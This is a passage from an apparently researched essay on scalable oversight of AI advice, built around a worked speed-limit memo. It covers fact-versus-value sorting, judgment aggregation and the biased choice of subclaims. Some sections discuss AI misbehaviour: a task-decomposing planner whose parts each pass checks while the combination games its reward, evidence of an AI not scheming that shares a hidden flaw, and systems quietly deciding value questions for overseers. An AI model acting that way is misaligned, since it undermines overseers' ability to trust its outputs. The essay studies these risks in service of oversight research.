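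Judges have tried to make this decision more mechanical. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand proposed that failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. Suppose warning signs on Mill Road would cost $10,000 a year and remove a one in 100 chance of a death. Under Hand's formula, the city is negligent for not installing them if a death should count as a loss of more than $1 million. AI systems could check the cost and the probability, but someone would still have to decide the value of a life.

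Another approach is to replace the standard with a fixed rule. In 1927, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the Supreme Court that a driver who can't otherwise be sure whether a train is dangerously close must stop and get out to look. Seven years later, the Court limited that rule in an opinion by Justice Benjamin Cardozo. He pointed out that getting out is sometimes more dangerous than staying in the car, and may be useless because a train can arrive before the driver is back behind the wheel. Holmes's rule was easy to check, but like a death rate that stands in for "dangerous", it gave the wrong answer in cases he had not considered.

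American courts usually leave the question of negligence to a jury. California's standard verdict form for negligence cases splits the jury's decision into several questions, including whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial cause of the harm, but it keeps whether the defendant was negligent as a single question.

The legal category is useful to an overseer because it determines who should answer. An AI system could label a subclaim "mixed", attach the facts it has checked, and send it to a person. But a freelance rater at an AI company lacks a jury's legal authority to apply the community's standard of care. If she decides that the city was negligent, she is giving a personal opinion unless the city has told her which standard to use.

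### Sorting factual statements from opinions

Somebody has to apply these labels, and people find it hard to sort even ordinary political statements. In 2018, Pew Research Center asked 5,035 American adults to classify five factual statements and five opinions, regardless of whether they thought each statement was accurate. Only 26% classified all five factual statements correctly, and 35% classified all five opinions correctly. Someone guessing would get a perfect score on either set about 3% of the time, which means many respondents did understand the distinction. But members of both parties were more likely to call a statement factual if it favoured their own side.

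*Fact-opinion differentiation* (Mettler and Mondak, 2024) found that nearly half of its American respondents did no better than chance at sorting 12 statements into facts and opinions. Respondents with more polarised feelings about the two parties were more likely to treat their own side's statements as facts and the other side's as opinions. An overseer with strong views on speed limits might therefore see "Mill Road is dangerous" as a fact if she supports lower limits, or as an opinion if she opposes them.

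These results probably understate the difficulty of sorting the statements in a memo, because most of the statements Pew tested had a clear answer. Pew also included two borderline statements but left them out of its main scores. One claimed that voter fraud had "undermined" election results. That is harder to check than a count of fraudulent votes, because someone must decide how much fraud it takes to undermine a result.

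Language models may be better at this kind of sorting, but the available figures don't settle whether they are. Claimify, the claim-extraction system, was good at recognising sentences that contain a factual claim, but that doesn't show whether the claims it extracts are free of value judgments. A system could correctly recognise that "Mill Road is dangerous and carries 10,000 vehicles a day" contains a factual claim and still list "Mill Road is dangerous" as one. The three models that sorted HealthBench's criteria had a task closer to the overseer's, and they agreed only moderately.

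Some sorting errors are also worse than others. If a system mistakenly sends the overseer a factual subclaim, she loses a few minutes. If it labels a value judgment as factual, it makes a decision for her without her knowledge. Suppose she thinks the second error is nine times as bad as the first. By the same formula as before, the system should label a subclaim "factual" only when it is at least 90% sure, and send her the rest.

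## From settled subclaims back to a verdict

Even if the sorting works and AI systems correctly settle every factual subclaim in the speed-limit memo, the overseer still has to get from those answers to a verdict. The four-premise argument assumes she can. She could write a rule, such as "approve any limit that adds less than 150,000 hours of travel time per death prevented", and let a program apply it to the facts. But when people apply even a very simple rule themselves, their verdicts may differ from those of a program that applies the rule to their factual answers.

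### Facts first or verdict first

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this with four invented codes for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartments and forum comments. Each code listed three features, any one of which was a violation. For example, a dog violated the pet code if it was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking.

The researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments for each code and recruited 3,373 people through Mechanical Turk. For each item, 20 people answered only the factual questions, such as whether the dog was large, without seeing the code. The researchers counted a violation whenever someone answered yes to any of the three questions. Another 20 people read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then chose the features that justified their answer.

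Logically, the two procedures should give the same results, but the mechanical one found more violations under all four codes. The average gap was less than eight percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups gave significantly different answers on 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals. For meals that the people answering factual questions were divided over, the figure was 63%.

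The people who judged violations directly were also less willing to say that a feature was present, for 11 of the 12 features, so ignoring the code does not fully explain their judgments. A small drop in that willingness can have a large effect on the verdict when any one feature is enough for a violation. If a rater says yes to each of three borderline features 20% of the time, independently, she will report at least one feature 49% of the time. If she says yes to each 10% of the time, that falls to 27%.

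In MIT's *Study*, a news article about the paper, senior author Marzyeh Ghassemi says that people would label features differently if they knew the labels would be used to make a judgment. The experiment only partly supports this. The researchers told a third group the purpose of the questions, such as finding dogs suited to small indoor spaces, but a gap remained under every code. For meals and dogs, this group's answers did not differ significantly from those of people who did not know the purpose. Giving the verdict oneself may matter more than knowing that somebody will give one.

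A system trained on the mechanical labels will reproduce the difference. Balagopalan and colleagues found that such models reported more violations than people did. Using the mechanical labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data.

### Which answer is the error?

Balagopalan and colleagues say the direct verdicts are arguably the correct ones if the aim is to automate people's judgments. They suggest that people gave the benefit of the doubt in their verdicts because a wrong accusation can harm someone, whereas a wrong description is merely inaccurate. This is another case of inductive risk, since how large a dog must look before a rater calls it large depends on what will happen to its owner.

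Another possibility is that people consider a rule's purpose. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that people and language models judge violations by a rule's purpose as well as its text. A rater who thinks the pet code exists to prevent noise and damage might excuse a large but calm greyhound. That would be sensible for a landlord, but it could also be a mistake, because the code bans large dogs without exception and a tenant who gave up her large dog to comply could fairly complain.

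Another possible explanation is that people adjust their view of the facts to fit the verdict they are moving towards, which psychologists have found sometimes happens in complex cases. Balagopalan and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because the order of the questions made no significant difference when they checked it on part of the data. But people in their experiment judged one photograph in a few seconds, and an overseer who spends a day with a memo has more time to talk herself out of an unwelcome estimate.

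The paper's results support the conclusion that the factual questions were incomplete, because words such as "large" and "high sugar content" don't specify how much is enough, and each group filled the gap in its own way. This is narrower than the paper's own conclusion, which is that people's judgments about rules can't be neatly divided into finding facts and applying the rule. If the code had banned dogs over 25 kilograms and the raters had known each dog's weight, they would have had much less room to disagree. This is another reason for an overseer to ask for quantities, such as the hours that drivers would lose.

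### Three judges and two majorities

Even with precise subclaims, a different problem arises when several people share the decision. Dev, Ana and Eva are judging the memo as a panel. According to the memo, the limit would prevent two deaths a year but take up 400,000 hours, or 200,000 hours per death prevented. Dev and Eva value a life at more than 200,000 hours, and Ana values it at less. But Eva doubts the estimate of two deaths, and without it she sees no case for the limit.

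| | Is the death estimate sound? | If so, does the gain outweigh the delay? | Is the memo good advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | yes | yes | yes |
| Ana | yes | no | no |
| Eva | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

The panel's majority answers are inconsistent even though each person's answers are consistent. A majority accepts each premise, but a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from the two together. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, because they first noticed it in courts with several judges.

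List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, prove that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. They consider methods that accept any combination of opinions from individually consistent members, treat all members alike, and treat all propositions alike. The last condition means that the group's answer to each proposition depends only on the members' answers to it, and in the same way for every proposition. No such method can guarantee that the group's answers are consistent and complete and include everything they imply.

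A panel therefore has to give something up. It could let a chairperson decide, keep talking until its members' opinions line up better, or require more than a simple majority. With k propositions, requiring more than (k − 1)/k of the members to support each one guarantees consistency. For the three propositions in the table, that means more than two thirds, so a panel of three would have to be unanimous and would accept none of them. For ten propositions, the requirement is more than 90%.

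### Voting on premises or on the conclusion

Most panels will choose between two simpler methods. The memo passes if the members vote only on the premises and let the conclusion follow, but fails if they vote only on the conclusion. Voting on the premises suits the proposal better, because the panel can then give reasons for its verdict and AI systems can check the factual ones.

Deciding each subclaim by majority vote can produce a verdict that nobody supports. List and Pettit describe three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a guard against electrocution. Each will agree only if they believe that the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee answers no to a different one of these questions, so all three oppose the guard. But every question gets a yes from two of the three, so voting question by question would approve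 it.

Checking the facts doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose AI systems prove that the guard works, and the employee who doubted it now supports it. One colleague still thinks the danger isn't serious, and the other still thinks the loss is too much to bear. Every premise has majority support, but two of the three employees reject the conclusion. Checking the facts can solve the problem for the speed-limit panel, because its members disagree about only one value question. If the AI systems convince Eva that the estimate is sound, she joins Dev and the memo passes by either method.

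Rabinowicz and Bovens (2004), in *Democracy and Argument*, show that voting on premises is clearly better than voting on the conclusion if the group must reach the right answer for the right reasons. If only the final answer matters, voting on premises is still more reliable in most cases, but voting on the conclusion is sometimes better.

Suppose a memo is good advice only if two factual subclaims are both true. Three judges each assess both subclaims, and each judgment independently has a 70% chance of being right. The table shows the chance that the panel's verdict is correct.

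| | Voting on premises | Voting on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both subclaims are true | 61% | 49% |
| Only one is true | 83% | 89% |
| Neither is true | 95% | 98% |

Voting on premises is better than voting on the conclusion at recognising a good memo, but worse at rejecting a bad one. An overseer who mainly fears approving bad advice might therefore prefer a vote on the conclusion. These figures apply only to questions with right answers, so they don't show which method is better when the judges disagree about how many hours a life is worth.

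Voting on premises also gives people a reason to misreport what they believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, deciding each proposition independently protects a group from strategic voting, but voting on premises leaves the conclusion without that protection. Ana thinks the death estimate is sound but opposes the limit. If she votes that the estimate is unsound, she and Eva form a majority against it, and the memo fails. A developer who trained a fact-checker on her vote would be teaching it something she thinks is false. Ana would have less reason to misreport if people voted separately on the premises and the conclusion, and the premise votes were used only to decide what to check next.

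### Weights that change with the case

A single overseer avoids the problems of voting, but her verdict may still not follow from her weights. Rules like "at most 150,000 hours per death" assume that an hour always counts the same. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy rejects this kind of assumption. On his view, which he calls holism about reasons, a consideration that favours an action in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. For example, having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but that reason may disappear if the lender stole the book from a library.

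Suppose 120,000 of the 400,000 hours in the memo come from drivers who now save time by breaking the existing limit but would obey the new one. Ana may think people have no claim to time they gained illegally. If she leaves those hours out, 280,000 remain, or 140,000 for each death prevented, and she approves the new limit. If she includes them, the figure is 200,000 and she rejects the new limit. She and the AI systems can agree on every number, and the verdict will still depend on whether she counts those hours.

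Generalists, who believe that morality rests on principles, have a good reply. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, for example, argue that holism is compatible with principles because a principle can include its own exceptions. Ana's principle could be that lost hours count against a limit unless drivers gained them by speeding. The weight of a lawful hour would then stay fixed. Dancy doubts that anyone could complete the list of exceptions, because someone can always think of another case.

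For one memo, Ana needs only the exceptions that matter on these roads, and she can add them when she sees the facts. But the developer of a rubric with fixed points has to think of every exception in advance.

An overseer can test whether her weights are stable by judging two invented memos with the same number of deaths and hours. In one, the people who die are speeding drivers, and in the other, they are children walking to school. If she accepts 100,000 hours per death in the first case and 300,000 in the second, a single weight for "a death" misrepresents her judgments. Two weights would fix that comparison, but a third memo might require another change.

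The pet code experiment can't show whether Dancy is right about holism. Under its rules, any one feature was enough for a violation, whatever else was true of the dog, and the two groups mainly disagreed about which features were present. To test holism, researchers would need to give people facts they all accept and see whether they weigh those facts differently when other facts change.

### When neither option is better

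Ana knows what she would accept, but another overseer, Farah, may have no exact figure even after considering every relevant fact. She is sure that the limit is worthwhile if preventing each death takes fewer than 50,000 hours, and sure that it isn't if it takes more than 400,000. At 200,000, neither option seems better to her.

Farah can test whether the two options are equally good by imagining a small improvement to one of them. If they were equal, the improvement would make that option better. Suppose a change to the traffic lights reduces the time lost from 200,000 hours per death to 195,000. If Farah still can't say that the limit is better, the options weren't equal. Joseph Raz treats this as a mark of incommensurable options, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. He concludes that reason doesn't settle such a choice, so a person may choose either.

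Ruth Chang argues that options like these can still be comparable. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative, and a slightly more creative Mozart would not clearly be ahead. Yet both are far more creative than a very bad painter, so it would be odd to say that musicians and painters can't be compared at all. Chang calls the relation between Mozart and Michelangelo "parity", a fourth possibility besides better, worse and equal.

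Other philosophers explain such cases by saying that "better" is vague, as "tall" is. Farah may also be unsure of her own values and find a sharper answer if she thinks for longer. An overseer would find it hard to tell from her answers alone which explanation is right, but needs to handle such cases in much the same way whichever it is.

A break-even figure can still settle the matter for someone like Farah, who has no exact weight, if it falls outside her unclear range. A figure of 200,000 hours per death falls inside it, so more argument about whether the true figure is 195,000 or 205,000 won't help her. But if AI systems found that the limit prevents ten deaths a year for the same total number of hours, the figure would fall to 40,000 and she would approve it. If they found that it prevents only 0.8 deaths, the figure would rise to 500,000 and she would reject it.

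Raz also describes people who refuse to make certain comparisons. He argues that someone who would name a price for abandoning a friend doesn't have the attitude that friendship requires. An overseer might feel the same about naming the number of hours that justifies a death. She can refuse to state a figure, but the city must still set a speed limit, and its choice will have a break-even figure whether or not anyone calculates it. By publishing that figure, the city can show residents what it accepted without claiming that a life is worth exactly that much.

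When Farah labels training data, she should be able to answer "neither is better." If a developer makes her choose "good advice" or "bad advice" at 200,000 hours, she may pick one almost at random, and a system trained on many such labels could infer a precise exchange rate that she doesn't hold.

### Sound parts, bad combination

When an AI system writes the memo, the system also decides how to put the parts together. Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025), in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, propose a form of amplification in which this step is especially important. Christiano and colleagues' original method relies on people to split up hard tasks, which Mai and colleagues think won't scale. They would train an AI planner to do it:

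1. The planner splits a hard task into subtasks.
2. A human-level AI system solves each subtask and judges whether the solution fits human values. People regularly retrain this system as their values change.
3. The planner combines the solutions.
4. A program checks whether the combined answer is correct. The planner's reward is the result of this check plus the sum of the judgments from the second step.

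The method has no step for directly judging whether the combined answer fits human values. It relies instead on what Mai and colleagues call the part-to-complete generalization hypothesis, that a planner trained to produce acceptable parts will also combine them acceptably. They expect this to hold to some extent, but they present no experiments and say researchers need to measure it.

Their own example shows how this could fail. An AI agent has to book a restaurant that suits a group of friends. It has three harmless subtasks: ask a person which restaurants they like, find one that everyone likes, and book a table. A good agent does these in order and books one table. A bad one books a table at every restaurant that anyone mentions, and only then looks for one that suits the whole group. The friends get a suitable table, but several other restaurants hold tables for people who won't come.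 If the final check covers only whether the group has a suitable table, both agents could pass.

A memo can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the lower limit prevents two deaths a year and adds 400,000 hours of travel time if the city installs speed cameras. Without cameras, most drivers ignore the limit, so it prevents only 0.4 deaths and adds 100,000 hours. The memo could correctly say that a limit with cameras prevents two deaths and that a limit without cameras adds 100,000 hours. An overseer who combines those two figures gets 50,000 hours per death prevented, which looks favorable. The actual ratios are 200,000 with cameras and 250,000 without, so Ana would reject both options.

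Mai and colleagues suggest three remedies. Developers could restrict how the planner combines solutions, for example by forbidding the kind of nested loop that produced the extra bookings. They could keep the subtasks fairly substantial, because very simple ones leave more of the difficulty to the step that combines them. They could also have a human-level AI judge a summary of the whole answer. For the memo, judging a summary seems most useful, because anyone who asked which single policy had both figures would find the mistake. But the planner might leave the cameras out of the summary.

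They also argue that splitting a task makes it harder for a system to exploit loopholes, since every part has to pass a separate check. The restaurant example gives some reason for doubt, because every part passes and the only fault is the order of the parts. The project's web page, *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, lists robustness to reward hacking as one of its central questions, and the question still seems open.

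### Ten studies with one weakness

A memo whose subclaims are all about the same policy can also give the wrong impression of how strongly they support it. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, ten research papers each provide evidence that a new AI system isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If the papers are independent, together they make scheming look very unlikely. But if all ten depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory might be wrong, scheming is much more likely than the number of papers suggests, even when each paper is correct about its own evidence and states its uncertainty honestly.

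The same arithmetic applies to traffic studies. Suppose an overseer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the limit would prevent at least two deaths a year. Ten studies then all find that it would. Each study had an 80% chance of finding this if it was true and a 40% chance if it was false. If the studies are independent, the probability rises to 99.9%.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that all ten studies used a flawed method, perhaps one that counts lives saved by safer cars as lives saved by lower limits, and that this method would give each study an 80% chance of a favourable result whatever the truth. The probability then falls to about 83%. A council that wanted to be 95% sure would approve the limit in the first case and ask for better evidence in the second, even though the ten studies report the same findings in both cases.

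Bowkis and colleagues name three sources of such connections. AI systems may share training data and weights, human reviewers may share biases, and the research itself may share assumptions and methods. A system that writes ten reports and then checks them could introduce both the first and the third. The researchers add that papers in a group can depend on each other even when no two of them are correlated, so comparing papers in pairs won't reveal every connection.

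This is a problem for debate and amplification because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, most protocols assume that combining the answers is straightforward. It is straightforward in a deductive argument, where true premises guarantee a true conclusion. But if the answers are probabilities, the overseer also needs to know how they are related. AI systems could look for a shared flaw first, but failing to find one would not prove that none exists.

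An overseer would have less to combine if an AI system picked the three most important studies, but would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest another approach, in which a system condenses a body of research into a few new pieces of work. Developers would score these by how well a second system could use them to predict the original conclusions. However, a condensed version of the ten traffic studies could get a perfect score by reproducing their shared mistake.

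## How the choice of subclaims builds in values

Even if every subclaim in the speed-limit memo is true and the overseer combines them correctly, her verdict can still depend on who wrote the list. That person chose which facts to include, how to measure them and what to compare them with, and a fact-checker who works through the finished list has no reason to question those choices.

### Two honest lists

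Two groups each send Ana a list of facts about the lower limit. A road-safety charity sends the first:

- The limit would prevent two deaths a year.
- It would prevent 30 serious injuries a year.
- Drivers would lose 400,000 hours a year.

A trade union sends the second:

- The limit would prevent two deaths a year.
- Drivers would lose 400,000 hours a year.
- A quarter of those hours would come from low-paid shift workers, who drive in from the outskirts because no buses run at night.

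Ana still counts a life as 150,000 hours and a serious injury as 5,000. She also counts an hour double when a shift worker loses it. The table shows her verdict based on each list alone, on both together, and on both plus a fact neither group mentioned: parents would save 80,000 hours a year because more children could walk to school.

| Facts Ana considers | Benefit in hours | Cost in hours | Verdict |
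|---|---|---|---|
| The charity's list | 450,000 | 400,000 | approves |
| The union's list | 300,000 | 500,000 | rejects |
| Both lists | 450,000 | 500,000 | rejects |
| Both lists and the walks to school | 530,000 | 500,000 | approves |

Every claim is true, and Ana's weights stay the same. Neither group has to be dishonest, because a charity that counts injuries and a union that represents shift workers each know most about their own subject. Combining the lists gives Ana more information, but she still can't tell whether anything is missing.

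### What a fact-check misses

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) lists ways to mislead people with true statements, such as omitting key facts, cherry-picking examples and treating some facts as more important than others. Stray argues that these methods work so well that even the most biased media sources very rarely lie outright.

A missing consideration is hardest to notice when it has no obvious number. A council member may object to the lower speed limit because she thinks the city should interfere less with how people drive. Traffic studies don't measure liberty, so an AI system that builds its list of subclaims from them will probably leave it out. The nearest factual subclaim might be that police would fine 12,000 people a year for driving at speeds that are now legal, but someone has to think to ask for that figure.

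The choice of measure can also change which policy looks better. Suppose the two people the limit would save each year are typically pedestrians with about ten years left to live, for a total of 20 years of life. A training scheme for young motorcyclists would prevent only one death a year but save 50 years of life. The council would favour the limit if it counted deaths and the scheme if it counted years of life. Evidence can settle both counts, but choosing which to use means deciding whether a young person's death is a greater loss than an old person's.

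Every claim about an effect also needs a baseline, the situation the author compares the outcome with. Suppose road deaths would fall from four a year to two under the limit, but safer cars would reduce them to three without it. Against a baseline of three, the limit prevents one death a year instead of two, and the hours lost per death prevented rise from 200,000 to 400,000. Eva, who values a life at 300,000 hours, would approve the limit with a baseline of four but reject it with a baseline of three. In this case three is the correct baseline, and a good checker could say so.

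Other choices of baseline depend on values. Rebuilding six junctions might prevent as many deaths as the limit and cost drivers nothing, but cost taxpayers $3 million. An author who thinks the city should never raise taxes will compare the limit only with doing nothing, which will make the limit look more attractive.

The level of detail can also change how an overseer sees the case. If the city has 200,000 drivers, the average driver loses two hours a year, or about 20 seconds a day. But if 10,000 of them are the shift workers, who together lose 100,000 hours, each shift worker loses ten hours a year. An author can also split the limit's benefit into separate claims about the deaths prevented among children, cyclists, older pedestrians and drivers. An overseer who counts claims would then find four for the limit and one against, although the limit saves no more lives than before.

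Finally, an author can present a value judgment as a fact about somebody else. Suppose the memo claims that the benefits exceed the costs "at the national transport department's standard value of a life", which is 250,000 hours. A checker can look up the figure, multiply it by two deaths, compare the result with 400,000 hours and correctly mark the claim as true. The claim contains no thick term and needs no unusual standard of proof. But it settles the trade-off between deaths and hours without a council vote, and Ana would have voted against the department's figure.

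### The science court

Scientists' earlier attempts to settle facts separately from policy help show who should write the list of subclaims. In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution in which scientists on opposite sides of a technical dispute would argue before scientific judges, while politicians kept control of policy. Journalists later called it the "science court".

Mazur (1993) gives an insider's account in *The Science Court*. He had made a similar proposal himself. In his example, the judges could decide whether a given dose of radiation might cause a given number of cancers, but they had no special authority to decide how many cancers society should accept in return for electricity.

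By 1976 a task force under President Ford was planning a trial run and had added a useful step, in which the two sides would first identify the relevant facts they agreed on. Physics Today (1976) reported in May that the task force had not yet chosen a policy issue or set a timetable. About 250 people later attended a meeting on the idea in Leesburg, Virginia, where the anthropologist Margaret Mead, its best-known critic, came to support a trial run. But the plans faded after Jimmy Carter became president in January 1977, because his administration had other priorities.

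Some critics of the science court thought that nobody could separate scientific facts from values. Others feared an authoritarian body that would dictate the truth, and the name "science court" encouraged that fear. Mazur and Kantrowitz later ran small versions of the court at universities, which give some evidence on the first objection.

Mazur's own test concerned the possible health hazards of high-voltage power lines. Two scientists who opposed a line wrote a list of their factual claims. Scientists on the other side criticised the claims as vague and untestable, and generally found the revised list much better. The two groups had testified at the same hearings for three years without discussing their disagreements directly. When they compared positions point by point, they found that they disagreed about less than they had thought, and they resolved some disputes just by making a statement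 less extreme or more specific.

Mazur concluded that separating factual questions from policy is easy in practice. He had supported an experiment from the start and refereed this test himself, so an independent evaluation would be more convincing. His evidence also concerns whether people can state factual questions clearly, not whether they chose the right ones. The power-line list consisted of claims about hazards. The line's supporters could make those claims more precise, but a policymaker would also need to know what people would lose without the line.

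The same is true of Mazur's example from Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State where chemicals had leaked from a dump. As he says, whether the chemicals made residents ill is a purely factual question. A council that asked only this, however, would overlook residents who stayed healthy but could no longer sell their homes.

In all these tests, nobody could use the existing data to settle the claims that the two sides still disputed at the end. Mazur therefore decided that a science court didn't need judges. A referee could help the two sides write one list of agreed facts and another of disputed claims. For the speed limit, these lists would be more useful to the council than a declaration that one side had won, although the council would still have to vote without knowing which of the disputed claims were true.

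### Who decides what to study

American regulators faced a similar problem with toxic chemicals. In 1983 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended a clear distinction between risk assessment and risk management. Risk assessment estimates how likely and serious a harm is, and risk management decides what to do about it. The Council did not want agencies to put the two in separate organisations. It also recognised that assessors must sometimes choose between assumptions when the science can't settle which is right.

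A 1996 report from the Council recommended that people with a stake in a decision help define the problem from the beginning, including which harms the analysts should study. Analysts and the public would then keep exchanging questions and findings throughout the work. Before anyone estimated the effects of a lower limit, parents could ask the city to count the walks their children no longer take. Under a strict reading of the 1983 distinction, they might not see the list of harms until the analysts had finished it.

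The 1996 approach is better for the speed-limit memo because it deals with omissions while there is still time to collect the missing data. But it is slower, so a developer with thousands of practice memos could ask people which harms matter for a whole class of memos, such as those about road safety.

### Which claims fact-checkers pick

Journalists who check politicians' statements also have to choose from far more claims than they can examine. The political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued in 2013 that fact-checkers had no sound method for choosing, so a count of a politician's false statements might depend more on which statements were checked than on the politician. Michelle Amazeen, a communication researcher, replied that Uscinski and Butler had overgeneralised and that different fact-checkers usually reached the same conclusion about the same claim.

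In 2018 Chloe Lim compared two American fact-checkers, PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. Their checks overlapped on only about one statement in ten. The two fact-checkers agreed fairly well on statements that were clearly true or false, but much less on those in between.

Amazeen's reply reasonably defends individual ratings, but it doesn't answer the complaint about selection. Suppose a politician makes 100 statements and 20 are false. One fact-checker examines ten statements and finds eight false, while another examines ten different ones and finds one false. Every rating could be correct, yet the first fact-checker's readers would think the politician a liar and the second's would think her unusually honest. Taking a random sample of her statements would solve this problem, but sampling wouldn't work for the memo because there is no complete set of relevant facts to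 sample from.

### Which values AI debaters raise

If AI systems choose the subclaims, it matters which considerations they tend to mention. In *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared debates by five AI systems with one human debate on each of 60 topics from Chinese debating competitions. An AI annotator linked each argument to ten broad values, such as security, tradition and self-direction (which includes freedom of choice).

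The AI debates covered slightly more values than the human ones, averaging between 5.4 and 5.6 out of ten compared with 4.9. This slightly eases the worry that AI systems would leave values out. But the systems emphasised somewhat different values from people. When Li and colleagues picked the three most prominent values in each debate, an AI debate shared about two of them with the human debate on the same topic. Two groups of people might differ by just as much, but the study had only one human debate per topic, so it can't show whether they would.

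Each AI speech also mixed more values. The researchers asked 120 judges from university debate teams to compare debates without knowing who had written them. When a comparison included a human debate, the judges chose it as more focused 74% of the time. An overseer may therefore hear about safety, freedom, fairness and tradition in a single answer without learning which the case depends on. Li and colleagues did not test whether this changes verdicts.

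### Splitting neutrality into criteria

AI companies have tried to measure whether their systems favour one political side, and have done so by splitting "neutral" into smaller criteria. In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), there are five kinds of bias:

1. dismissing the user's political view
2. amplifying the user's political view
3. expressing political opinions as the system's own
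4. covering one side more fully than another
5. refusing to discuss a political question without a good reason

OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics and had a language model grade the answers for bias. By this measure, its GPT-5 models were about 30% less biased than earlier ones. OpenAI recognises that emphasis or selective evidence can bias an answer "even when individual facts are correct", which is the problem with Ana's two lists. But it left web search out of the test because separate systems choose the sources. The test therefore doesn't cover which traffic studies a search returns, and the speed-limit memo would depend heavily on those studies.

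Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending a Republican health policy and another defending a Democratic policy. A grader model checked whether the two answers were equally helpful and well supported, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the system refused to answer.

The first two criteria produced different rankings. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness, at 97%, but was not among the four systems that most often acknowledged opposing views. Meta's Llama 4 was among those four, although it scored by far the lowest for even-handedness, at 66%. A company that wanted to call its system neutral could choose the criterion on which the system scored well. Anthropic accepts that other measures might give very different results, and adds that a system is less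 likely to pass the more criteria there are.

Graders can also agree on criteria that miss something important. Two of the grader models gave the same even-handedness judgment 92% of the time. If a system wrote one memo for the lower limit and one against it, both could be detailed and well sourced without mentioning shift workers. The pair would score well because both memos omit the same thing.

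### Answers that both sides approve of

Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) concludes that true political neutrality is impossible for an AI system, though developers can approximate it in several ways. One way is to ask people who disagree whether an answer fairly includes their perspective. Stray proposes that a system should give the answer with "maximum equal approval", meaning that the share of people who say yes is as high as possible and the same on both sides.

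Suppose three versions of the memo get these ratings from drivers and parents:

| Version | Drivers who approve | Parents who approve |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 40% |
| Second | 65% | 65% |
| Third | 50% | 50% |

Both groups prefer the second version to the third, so the third is eliminated. Neither the first nor the second is preferred over the other by both groups, so the choice between them depends on balance. The second is chosen because it has no gap between the groups.

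Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested the idea with 7,434 Americans and 20 disputed issues, including abortion and gun control. Participants stated their position on an issue, read an AI answer to a question about it, and rated the answer. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

A "balanced" answer, with one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs, received an average approval of 0.68 from the more conservative side and 0.69 from the more liberal side. It came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues. People gave slightly higher approval, about 0.75, to answers that argued only for their own side. The gap was much larger on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 percentage points lower for the balanced answer than for one on their side.

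Stray and colleagues criticise the companies' tests for relying on a single liberal-conservative division and for not using human ratings to define neutrality. The first criticism is fair for the speed limit example, where drivers and parents might come from either party. They also call the companies' methods proprietary and opaque, which seems too harsh on Anthropic, since it published its dataset and grading instructions.

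The approval test helps check a list of subclaims because people can complain about what the author left out or object to how the memo frames the choice. Some participants who disliked an answer said it applied cost-benefit analysis to moral problems, which they found dehumanising. A list that contains only deaths and hours could get the same complaint, even from someone who accepts both figures.

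But people can approve of a list without knowing what is missing. Approval also depends on whom the researchers ask. Stray and colleagues suggest a rule for choosing the sides that guarantees representation to any like-minded group making up at least 1/*k* of the population, where *k* is the number of sides. The shift workers are 5% of the city's drivers, so this rule would guarantee them a place only if there were at least 20 sides. Stray thinks three to five may be the practical limit. He would also consider including a smaller group when an issue has serious consequences for many people, but somebody would have to make that judgment.

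Another difficulty is that large surveys of how people perceive AI answers are too expensive to run regularly, according to an article from Stanford's Graduate School of Business. The article suggests that companies could survey small groups and train AI systems on their responses. Such a system might predict drivers' and parents' reactions fairly well, but it would have little data on any group the survey left out.

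### Adding claims and accepting lists

One remedy for a biased list is to let opponents add to it. If the union's list left out injuries, an AI debater arguing for the limit could add them, and its opponent could then add the shift workers. Debate suits this well because each side has a reason to look for what the other omitted.

The debaters may add too many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems persuade people partly through the number of claims they make. Ana could use her weights to exclude trivial additions. After she combines the two lists, she rejects the limit by a margin of 50,000 hours, so the 80,000 hours that parents would save could change her verdict. A claim that drivers would save 500 hours of visits to repair shops could change it only if many similar claims supported the same side. She can't tell whether the 12,000 fines are trivial until she decides how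 much she cares about liberty.

Debaters who want to persuade Ana will also raise only what they expect to matter to her. If she doesn't object to the city controlling how people drive, neither debater gains by mentioning the fines, even if half the residents would care about them. Residents' groups should therefore be able to add claims, even though they aren't debaters.

A stricter remedy is to require each side to accept the list before the council votes. This would force the charity and the union to deal with each other's facts. However, Mazur found that the side winning a policy fight was always reluctant to join a science court, apparently because it had little to gain. Supporters of the existing speed limit could keep it by never agreeing to a list. It seems better to let each side add claims and record its objections, but not veto the list.

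### Comparing several lists

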